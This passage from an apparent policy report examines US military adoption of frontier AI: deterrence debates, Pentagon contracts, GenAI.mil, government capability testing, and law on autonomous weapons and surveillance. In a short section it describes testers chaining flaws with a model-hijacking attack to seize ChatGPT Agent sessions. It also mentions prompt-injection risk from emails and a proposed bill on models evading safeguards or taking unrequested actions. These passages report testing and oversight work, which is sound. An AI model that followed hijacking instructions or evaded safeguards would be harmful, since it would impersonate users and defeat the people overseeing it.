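Jason Ross Arnold's reply, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that a breakthrough in training is harder to detect than a missile launch because it might happen inside an ordinary-looking data centre. Deterrence fails if a government misses a breakthrough, and a government that wrongly suspects one might attack without cause. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered that deterrence doesn't need perfect information and that the alternatives are worse.

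MAIM also differs from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine that threatens to punish a country for launching an attack, because it threatens to attack a country that has not attacked anyone, for what it might soon be able to do. Such threats are harder to make credible and easier to misjudge. Companies improve their models all the time, so there is no obvious moment at which sabotage becomes justified. Sabotage would also only delay the targeted country, since it could rebuild. MAIM seems more convincing as a warning about what a crash programme might provoke than as a plan for keeping the peace.

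### Faster adoption

So far, the American government has mainly tried to adopt commercial models faster. The Action Plan called for this across the armed forces, and Hegseth's strategy required the Pentagon to make the latest models available within 30 days of their public release. Claude 3 had become available about eight months after its release.

In his spoken testimony, Mitre recommended that agencies make sure they understand the technology, let operators experiment with it on suitable networks, and plan for surprises, including China getting ahead. This advice would be useful even if superintelligence never arrives, and following it costs far less than a crash programme. It also fits the evidence that armed forces gain more from using a technology well than from having it first.

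The weakness of treating AI development as a defence priority is that officials can make speed the goal. Thirty days is very little time to find out how a new model behaves on military tasks, especially when developers have failed to notice misbehaviour in their own models for longer than that. A faster schedule would be safer if it applied to experiments first and operational use waited for the results.

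### Negotiated limits

Aschenbrenner thinks an AI treaty is "fanciful", since a few months of secret progress could be decisive. He compares it to an agreement to have no nuclear weapons at all, which would be unstable because the first country to cheat would gain an overwhelming advantage. The American-Soviet agreements of the 1980s were stable, he argues, because each side kept thousands of warheads, so cheating would have gained it little.

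That objection is only as strong as the second premise. If a secret lead takes years to become useful to an army, the side that cheats gains less and the other side has longer to respond. Slow adoption is therefore the best argument for an agreement, and it also weakens the case for racing. Cyber operations are again the exception, because the side that cheats might benefit almost at once.

Amodei's plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order. Each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, as Anthropic has already promised to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, for which they might need exemptions from competition law. Finally, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down for* (2026),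 democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, so that Chinese companies don't accelerate while American ones slow down.

The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that such a coalition leaves out most of the world. It proposes a United Nations process on verification before the next big jump in AI capability, and eventually a body with the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. Such a body would have more legitimacy than a coalition, but Qing, who wants a larger role for the UN, admits that the UN has struggled to coordinate AI governance.

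Inspectors would probably start with chips and data centres, which are expensive and use enough electricity to be hard to hide. They would find it much harder to detect a better training method that lets a company do more with the same chips. Evaluators inside the companies might notice one, but neither China nor the United States is likely to welcome the other's inspectors into its most advanced laboratories. In the game above, inspection only had to succeed more than half the time to remove the temptation to cheat. Nobody has shown that inspection could do so for AI, and whether it could would depend on how quickly a hidden programme could get ahead.

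Qing would begin with cooperation on disaster relief, which might build some trust but wouldn't test any of this. Exchanging warnings about flaws in AI models may be a better place to start. Qing writes that in 2026 a single flaw in widely used open models harmed companies in dozens of countries, and that incompatible rules for reporting flaws delayed the response. Both governments would benefit from faster warnings, and each would get some practice in checking what the other says about its AI.

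## What do developers and security agencies provide to each other?

Developers give armed forces and intelligence agencies their models, engineers to install them, training, and forecasts of what later models will be able to do. In return, developers get test data, briefings on military problems, and expertise that no private company has, such as detailed knowledge of nuclear weapons. They also get paid, but the sums on public record are tiny compared with their other revenue.

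### What the 2025 agreements exchange

The best evidence is the 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained by suing the Pentagon. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped with the lawsuit, has posted them on its website. They cover the agreements that the Pentagon's AI office made in mid-2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, along with some later amendments. The government blacked out much of the text. What remains is a fairly good guide to what the two sides agreed to exchange, but not to how much of it they delivered.

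Each company agreed to build prototypes of AI tools for uses ranging from combat to logistics. All four agreements also have an information-sharing provision, which The Intercept describes as a two-way exchange of data and expertise. The companies advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and brief it on how their models perform and how they expect the technology to develop. Google also agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on deploying it responsibly. Engineers and policy staff from all four companies take part in tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined situation and decide how they would respond.

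The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. According to the contracts, developers can anticipate the next wave of AI and help the Pentagon avoid "strategic surprise". That is plausible, since a developer may test a model for months before outsiders hear of it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work at OpenAI, says developers' forecasts so far contain little evidence and emphasise risks that suit the companies, such as an arms race. A forecast is probably most useful when the Pentagon can check it for itself, such as a forecast of whether the next model can write a working exploit.

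The Pentagon provides developers with benchmark datasets, which are collections of tasks with known answers. One might contain old intelligence reports, questions that officers asked about them and the answers that turned out to be right. A developer could not write a realistic test like this without help, because it has never seen the reports. The Pentagon can also brief the companies on its missions, the threats it faces and its plans for adopting AI.

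The companies learn from what the Pentagon chooses to show them, which doesn't include everything soldiers type. In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, OpenAI promises that data on the Pentagon's general chatbot platform will stay in the government's environment, and that it won't use this data to improve its public models.

Developers can also learn from staff who work alongside the users. An OpenAI amendment dated 27 February 2026 provides for company engineers to work inside the military, helping government employees install and use the models. The amendment lets the Pentagon send them to combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region such as the Middle East, but there is no public record of where any of them have gone. An unnamed official told DefenseScoop in June 2025 that access to "top tier talent" from companies like OpenAI was critical, so the Pentagon was evidently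 buying people's time as well as software.

Anthropic had engineers in place earlier. *A Tale of Three Contracts* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's account based on public and private sources, reports that Anthropic supplied Claude Gov along with separate software that could block requests or flag them for later analysis. It also reports that Anthropic's engineers helped with deployment and could monitor queries. If that is right, Anthropic had some view of how the military used Claude, but apparently not a full one, since its chief executive could not say whether Claude had played a part in the strike on the school in Minab.

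### Why the Pentagon uses prototype agreements

These arrangements all rely on "other transaction agreements," which Congress lets the Pentagon sign for prototypes. The agreements fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs how agencies compete, price and audit most federal purchases. The two sides can therefore negotiate most terms from scratch, and the company doesn't have to rebuild its accounts to government standards. If the prototype succeeds and the original award was competitive, the Pentagon can move to full production without holding another competition.

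This suits frontier AI. An ordinary contract describes the product in advance, but in June 2025 nobody could have described the model that OpenAI would be selling eight months later. The Pentagon and OpenAI could amend their agreement as the work grew, which is how they extended it to classified networks. The February amendment also includes testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", though the government has redacted the description of that work.

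The public learns less about these agreements. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, the journalist Jack Poulson explains that they are exempt from disclosure on USAspending.gov, the main public website on federal spending. Another database listed them, but in February 2026 its website began redirecting visitors to a system that requires an account. The Intercept published the documents about 14 months after most of the awards, and by then it had the classified-network agreement only for OpenAI.

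Some of this secrecy would exist under any form of contract, because the government cited military secrets and commercial confidentiality when it redacted the papers. Silence about testing is harder to justify. When DefenseScoop asked in August 2025 whether anyone had checked the four companies' models for safe military use before the awards, an official replied by describing the contracts' purpose. *The Business of Military AI*, a report from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, criticizes the lack of even basic information about which systems the Pentagon is adopting and how well they work.

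### GenAI.mil

The military's main use of frontier models, by number of users, is office work. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial chatbots, starting with Google's Gemini. It planned to open the site to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The Pentagon had also planned to add Claude but decided against it after its dispute with Anthropic, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

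Reuters reported in May 2026 that more than 1.3 million people had used the platform after five months. That is over 40 percent of those eligible if the total is 3 million, and roughly 16 times the estimated number of Maven users at the time. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, which covers the Pentagon AI office's name change in November, gives a later count of 1.7 million. These figures seem to include anyone who has ever used the platform, so many of those people could have tried it only once.

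ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on 31 August. For ChatGPT, this was more than six months after OpenAI announced in February that it was coming, although Hegseth's strategy calls for new models within 30 days of their public release. All three are cleared for Impact Level 5, the highest level for sensitive but unclassified data. OpenAI suggests using ChatGPT to summarise policy documents, draft contracting papers and compile compliance checklists. Someone familiar with the company's work told Vincent that staff could also use it for travel forms.

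Users disagree about how much AI helps. Vincent (2026) spoke to officials at a defence conference in September for *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. One keen official required staff to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it into the office. The rule was partly meant to make them learn, so it isn't good evidence that the work improved.

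Another official paid for Claude at home and could do work there in 20 minutes that took four hours on government systems. This official complained that GenAI.mil couldn't connect other software to its models, couldn't reach an email inbox and didn't let the official build agents. But the Pentagon's GenAI.mil task force taught sailors to build agents in July, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that users had already built hundreds of thousands. The official may have meant agents that can act in other systems, since many on GenAI.mil could be little more than chatbots with saved instructions.

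If the official's estimate is typical, the Pentagon is losing more from the restrictions around the models than from its choice of model. But some of those restrictions have a purpose, because an agent with access to an inbox would be open to prompt injection from malicious emails.

### From one model to several on classified networks

Until 2026 Claude was one of very few frontier models available for classified work. That changed quickly after the Pentagon and Anthropic failed to agree on limits to Claude's use. OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies: SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle joined soon afterwards, and The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals* includes it in the total.

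These companies supply different things. OpenAI, Google and xAI train frontier models. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mostly run the computers that models need, though Microsoft and Amazon also have their own AI tools. According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, Nvidia and the startup Reflection were included largely because they build open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that open models often suit national security better because users can fully understand and easily adapt them.

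Huang is right that open models are easy to adapt. But nobody fully understands them either, because a model's published parameters don't explain why it gives a particular answer. The bigger attraction for the Pentagon may be that a developer can't withdraw an open model once the military has a copy. The disadvantage is that the best open models are less capable than the best closed ones.

By 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Claude, according to Emil Michael, its technology chief. Maven had switched months earlier. Michael said relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of what happened with Anthropic, because the leading developer can change from month to month. His argument is sound, and it would apply equally if the Pentagon relied only on OpenAI.

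Michael also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. These are second-hand reports from an official who was defending the switch in public and in court. The users may also have been comparing new versions of ChatGPT with an old version of Claude, since the Pentagon had little reason to upgrade a model it was removing. An independent test on the same tasks would be more convincing, but the Pentagon has not published one.

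Switching models within months shows that the military was less dependent on Claude than it had seemed during the Iran war, when commanders reportedly relied on it heavily. Palantir's software made the switch easier, because the data and the users' screens could stay the same while the model changed. The Pentagon may therefore find it harder to stop relying on Palantir than on any AI developer.

### How much money do developers make from defence?

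The $200 million figure that news reports often give for each of the 2025 agreements is a ceiling, the most the Pentagon may pay. The amount it has legally committed, called an obligation, can be much smaller. For OpenAI, it was $1,999,998 at the time of the award, or 1 percent of the ceiling. At the end of March 2026, the contract database HigherGov still showed total obligations of about $2 million. By then, the agreement's listed potential value had risen by one dollar and its term had been extended by a year.

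Poulson found that OpenAI had received more from US Cyber Command, through a $3.5 million contract for "AI platform training". Public databases may miss classified spending, so the real totals could be considerably higher. The Pentagon did not immediately answer when Military Times asked about the financial terms of the May agreements.

Even the full ceiling would be a small part of a leading developer's income. Spread over two years, $200 million is $100 million a year. Poulson cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic's projected yearly revenue had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $19 billion in March 2026. The ceiling would come to about 0.5 percent of the later figure:

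*$100 million ÷ $19,000 million ≈ 0.5%*

For Google, whose parent company Alphabet took in more than $400 billion in 2025, it would be about 0.025 percent. Anthropic's projection also more than doubled in the months when its relationship with the Pentagon collapsed, so its business didn't depend on that customer. xAI is a partial exception because its owner, SpaceX, earns a great deal from launching military satellites and selling communications to the armed forces.

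Most of the Pentagon's AI money goes to companies other than frontier AI developers. Palantir and Anduril, which makes drones and other weapons, have received much of it, according to the Brennan Center. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous weapons and related systems for 2026 alone, and may spend as much as $9 billion on data centres and computing. In July 2026 it gave the consulting firm Accenture an $821 million order to connect and run its main data platform, more than four times the ceiling for any one frontier AI developer.

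Developers must therefore expect to gain something besides the current payments. One possibility is future sales, since a successful prototype can lead to a much larger production contract. Another is influence, since the information-sharing provision lets the companies advise their customer on how to use AI. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* also mentions a planned working group in which developers and cloud providers would meet the Pentagon's policy and operational staff. Experience with demanding users could help developers sell to banks and hospitals, which also worry about security. And a developer may want good relations with a government that can restrict its exports or tell contractors to stop using its products. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, August 2026) reported that technology companies were pitching ideas to keep getting federal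 contracts.

The Pentagon gets a very good price on these models because private investors have paid for nearly all of the research behind them. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 alone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. That is 150 times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. But a customer that provides so little of a company's income can't expect its spending to give it much influence, which may help explain why the Pentagon turned to legal threats when Anthropic refused its terms.

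### Testing models for dangerous abilities

Developers also work with government specialists who test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. The developer provides access to the model, often before release, and the agency provides expertise and an outside opinion. The two main partners are Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024.

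OpenAI gave an example in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two new security flaws. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the model itself, and in about half of its attempts could take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report.

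AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI had given the testers information that ordinary attackers don't have, including prototypes of the safeguards. Such access helps testers find more flaws in the time they have, but their success rate then overstates what an outsider could do. AISI's cyber tests of December 2026 depended on similar help, because the models' public safeguards were switched off.

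A developer can't easily judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon, because the details are classified. It would be illegal for a government expert to explain exactly why an answer would help. Anthropic has worked on this problem since 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the American nuclear arsenal.

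Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025) describes how the company and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) worked around the secrecy surrounding nuclear weapons. The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about topics such as reactors or nuclear medicine. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations. On several hundred artificial prompts that Anthropic wrote to test it, the classifier flagged 94.8 percent of the harmful ones and none of the harmless ones.

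That result is encouraging, but the test was small and artificial. The classifier still missed about one harmful prompt in 19. Even if 300 harmless prompts had produced no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 1 percent, or 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects. Anthropic found false alarms when it used the classifier on real traffic and news from the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons. A second check that considered related conversations together showed that the flagged conversations were harmless.

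Anthropic and the NNSA each gained something they could not have bought. Anthropic got a filter based on knowledge it isn't allowed to have, and the NNSA got a safeguard in a product that millions of people use. Anthropic also planned to share the method with other developers, which matters because someone blocked on Claude can try another model.

More of this cooperation has since moved out of public view. Tucker reported that the White House was working with developers on safety measures it had not disclosed. Executive Order 14409 provides for classified benchmarking of models and a process for selecting "trusted partners". There are good reasons to keep some tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass a test it had seen, and a published list of dangerous questions would help people who want to do harm. But a proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700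 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* argues that nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch errors, and that the order sets no criteria for becoming a trusted partner. It suggests using federally funded research centres as outside assessors and publishing the criteria.

A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would make some of the exchange compulsory. Large AI contractors would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their models' parameters, and whether the models have evaded safeguards or taken actions nobody asked for. Contractors would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). They would also have to confirm every 90 days that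 their information was still accurate.

The bill would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. Whether a company is covered could depend on how officials value its deal. OpenAI's 2025 agreement is well above the threshold if they count its maximum value, but far below it if they count only the $2 million that the Pentagon had committed.

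## What does the law allow in weapons and surveillance?

American law allows the Pentagon to build and use autonomous weapons, and it has no clear rule against an agency buying Americans' location records without a warrant. It forbids attacks on civilians and requires the government to get a court order before tapping an American's phone. These limits matter more now. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that in January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to make AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models.

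Several of the best-known limits on military AI are Pentagon policies rather than laws, so a defence secretary can rewrite them without a vote in Congress. A contract that allows any lawful use may therefore permit more after a policy change, even though no law has changed.

### The rules for attacks

The law of armed conflict applies to an attack regardless of what software helped plan it. The main written rules on choosing targets are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States never ratified the treaty but accepts the basic rules below as binding custom.

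Distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives. If they doubt whether a school or a house has a military use, the treaty requires them to presume that it doesn't. Vision software usually expresses doubt as a confidence score, such as 85 percent that an object is a missile launcher, but the law sets no minimum score. That score might be enough for a lone vehicle in a desert but far too low for one parked in a crowded street.

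The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" the attacker anticipates. Software can estimate how many people are likely to be in a building at two in the morning, but it can't calculate whether killing five of them would be excessive, because the law contains no formula for weighing lives against military advantage. A commander has to make that judgement and take responsibility for it.

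The rule of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, to choose weapons and timing that reduce harm to civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. What is feasible depends on the time and information available, so better software could make this rule stricter. If a program can compare old and new satellite images of a site in a minute, a commander will find it hard to argue there was no time to check. An army that has such a tool but doesn't use it may be in a worse legal position than an army without one.

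Investigators judge an attack by what the people responsible knew, or should have known, when they decided on it. An honest and reasonable mistake is not usually a war crime. If a model fails in a way that nobody could have foreseen, civilians may die without anyone committing a crime. That defence weakens as researchers document more of the ways models fail and people trust them too much.

### Reviewing new weapons

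Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires countries to determine whether a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare", would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States requires legal reviews under its own rules.

Frontier models fit this process badly. A missile changes little after lawyers review it, but a developer may replace a model within months. It is also unclear whether a model that drafts strike options is a weapon or a method of warfare. If it is neither, the army has no duty under Article 36 to review it, even though the model could influence more attacks than a single missile.

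The Pentagon is also speeding up some reviews. In autumn 2026 it told lawyers to finish reviewing counter-drone weapons generally within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Ten days may be enough for a device that jams or shoots down drones, but it would be very little time to examine a system that picks out people.

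### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot, though many people believe it does one or the other. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says that American policy does not prohibit these weapons, "contrary to a number of news reports".

The Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The current public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if it can select and attack targets by itself after activation, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

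Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous can depend on what counts as a specific group of targets. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. A missile that steers itself towards five tanks an operator has picked out is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone with orders to destroy any tank of that model in a valley is autonomous.

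Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. They must verify, among other things, that the weapon will operate only within the time and area its commander intended, that its design accounts for risks to anyone who isn't a target, and that lawyers have reviewed it. The main exemption covers systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they fire at objects rather than people. This is roughly how Patriot and Aegis work when they shoot down missiles automatically.

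The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior approvals "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver doesn't cover the legal review, which the directive requires in a separate part, so a weapon needed urgently still needs that review.

Some of the uses of AI that cause the most concern fall outside the directive. It doesn't apply to cyber capabilities, so an AI agent that breaks into networks by itself doesn't need approval under it. It also doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons, which probably excludes Maven. Even if officials treated Maven as part of a weapon, it would not need the senior approvals, because a person selects the targets. The directive binds only the Pentagon. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that it doesn't cover law enforcement, border control or the CIA, which has played an active part in armed drone operations.

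### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's best-known requirement is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". A 2018 US government paper called it a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

According to another paper from the Congressional Research Service (2026), the directive requires a person to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. Suppose a commander studies a valley, concludes that only enemy vehicles are there, and releases drones that choose their own targets for two hours. This could satisfy the directive, although nobody approved any particular strike.

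Some flexibility is reasonable because the crew of a ship facing 40 incoming missiles can't approve each interception, and a rule loose enough for them would be too loose for drones hunting soldiers in a town. But the Pentagon decides for itself what is appropriate, and outsiders have no standard to hold it to. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the 2023 revision for failing to clarify what counts as appropriate. Breaking Defense found that the revision made the approval process clearer but added no major new limits.

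### Is the Pentagon loosening its rules?

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The deadline passed on 3 September with no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text still appears to be in force. The 2024 defence act requires the secretary to report any change to the defence committees within 30 days, so Congress would soon learn of an unannounced change if the Pentagon obeys the law.

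The memorandum gives few clues about what the update should contain. It calls for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* says the update could radically change the American approach, but that is speculation until the Pentagon publishes the update.

The Pentagon's targeting manual is a better guide to where policy is heading. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes an unpublished revision of the manual that the Pentagon approved in April. The manual says that "a human initiates actions" in the current system. It describes a future in which AI initiates them while people monitor, and says the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal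 dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". If that is the practice, it is stricter than the directive requires. But a statement to a reporter isn't binding, and the official didn't say which decisions are critical.

The Pentagon doesn't always follow its existing AI guidelines. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four project officials told the auditors that their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's six "responsible AI" tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after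 deployment.

Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The tenets come from a 2021 memo rather than a binding instruction, but Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The office that helps teach staff about the tenets had filled only 3 of its 10 posts by February, and the auditors thought it was unlikely to fill the rest.

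### What Congress has required

Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to report on its autonomous weapons. The 2025 defence act requires a yearly report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver under Directive 3000.09, but neither provision prevents the Pentagon from approving or deploying a weapon.

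The 2027 act could go further. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft in June that largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The draft would write the Pentagon's review process into law, so a defense secretary could no longer abolish it with a new directive. It would also make "human judgment" more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the system record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

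Those records could be the most useful part, since investigators could compare what the system recommended with what people did. The draft would also create a database of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that these weapons work against realistic opponents, but Liang notes that the Pentagon has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

The Senate draft would ban using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban using AI to help choose nuclear targets, but a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. The House draft would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates its directive, and would otherwise leave more to the department's discretion.

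None of this is law yet. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that Congress still had to negotiate and pass the act before Democrats took control of both houses. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building the command that would use the weapons. In September Hegseth directed it to prepare this autonomous warfare command by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

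### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations want a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States opposes a ban and argues that automated targeting could hit military objectives more accurately and kill fewer civilians. By March 2026 the talks had produced proposals for political declarations and regulation, but no treaty.

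The talks work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. The UN General Assembly doesn't require consensus, and 166 countries voted there in December 2024 for a resolution calling for further consultations. But the Assembly can't bind its members, and a treaty would do little to restrain countries that refused to join. The State Department's declaration on responsible military AI is also voluntary and had 58 supporters by November 2024.

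### Foreign intelligence that includes Americans' messages

The legal limits on surveillance depend heavily on who the target is. To wiretap an American for intelligence purposes, the government generally has to convince a special court that the person is probably an agent of a foreign power. It needs no individual order to wiretap a foreigner abroad. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies make American companies hand over the emails, calls and messages of foreigners outside the country.

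The government had nearly 350,000 such targets a year, according to KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026). Some write to people in the United States, and agencies then hold both sides of the conversation. If a tenth of the targets each wrote to five different Americans, the collection would include messages from up to 175,000 Americans. That number is only an illustration, because the government has never published an estimate.

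Once the messages are in the database, officials can search it for an American's name without a warrant. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, told Congress that agencies shouldn't need a new warrant to look at information they have already collected lawfully. Opponents reply that the government never had a warrant for the American. Goitein (2026) argues in *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained* that the law has let the government evade privacy protections and spy on Americans.

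Judges also disagree about these searches. The special court has approved the agencies' search procedures, but a federal trial court in New York held in a decision released in January 2025 that such searches generally require a warrant. Nobody disputes that the programme is useful. The government says it contributes to most of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing, according to NEPM's *Why Congress is fighting over a central tool of American surveillance* (2026).

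Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lapsed on 12 June 2026, but agencies are still collecting intelligence under it. The FISA court approved a one-year certification in March, and the law lets agencies keep collecting until that certification expires, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains. In November the government asked Congress to restore Section 702. Lawmakers had still not decided whether to attach the restoration to the defence act or whether to require a warrant for searches about Americans.

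Language models make it less certain what counts as a query. The statute defines a query as the use of terms to retrieve communications of or concerning Americans. An official who types a name has clearly made one. It is less clear whether a model that reads the whole database and reports anything suspicious has made one, since nobody has entered a term. If it hasn't, the rules for queries about Americans might not apply until an official asks for more about a particular person, after the model has already read that person's messages.

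### A case: location records and profiles

Suppose an intelligence agency is looking for foreign spies in an American city of 500,000 people. It buys a year of location records that phone apps have collected, then has a model write a profile of every resident.

| Step | Does it need a warrant? | What lawyers disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Demand a year of location records from a phone company | Generally yes | Mostly exceptions, such as emergencies |
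| Buy similar records from a data broker | Agencies say no | Whether paying for records avoids the constitutional rule |
| Have a model link the records to names and write profiles | No settled requirement | Whether combining records can itself be a search |
| Look for a resident's name in Section 702 messages | Agencies say no | Whether each search needs its own warrant |
| Tap a resident's phone | Yes, or an individual order from the special court | Very little |

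The first row comes from *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The Supreme Court held that the government conducts a search when it obtains a week or more of a person's location history from a phone company, because the records reveal so much about private life. Such a search generally requires a warrant.

*Carpenter* did not address data that agencies buy. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not think the ruling required a warrant for data that anyone can buy. Agencies can also argue that app users agreed to share their location, and that foreign governments can buy the same records. Critics answer that a year of someone's movements reveals just as much when an agency buys the records as when it demands them. The critics seem to have the better argument about privacy. But people rarely find out that an agency has bought their data, so few can challenge the purchase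 in court.

The model's analysis of the data is the step in surveillance least covered by law. Courts usually consider how the government obtained information, not what it did with it afterwards. In a 2012 case about a GPS tracker, several justices suggested that long-term tracking could count as a search even if each separate observation did not. A lawyer could extend that idea to a model that infers someone's religion, illnesses and friends from scattered location data, but no court has settled whether it applies.

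The Defense Intelligence Agency also told Congress that it kept Americans' location records separate and had approved searches of them five times in two and a half years. The agency imposed that restraint on itself. In the imaginary city, a model would produce 500,000 profiles from one instruction.

An intelligence agency would still need an authorised purpose, and the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts records of how Americans exercise rights such as free speech, with exceptions that include authorised law enforcement. The agency in the example could face legal trouble if it had the model list everyone who attended a protest. But a profile can reveal that someone attended without mentioning the protest, for example by recording where they were that afternoon.

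Congress could settle whether the government may buy Americans' data from brokers. The House passed a bill to restrict these purchases in 2024, but the Senate did not. Senators Dick Durbin and Mike Lee have since proposed limits, according to Mondaq's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline For Extending FISA 702 Authorities*. Liang reports that the Senate's draft defence act is less specific about domestic surveillance than several other Democratic proposals.

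A framework that accompanied Biden's October 2024 memorandum barred national security agencies from using AI to track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights. Trump's June memorandum rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which appears to include that framework. It bars agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". This adds little, because unlawful surveillance was already illegal, and it doesn't settle whether buying location records is lawful. By its own terms, the memorandum creates no rights anyone can enforce in court. It also ordered new rules on AI in national security systems and a classified annex, so the public may never see some of the limits.

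### The European Union's exemption

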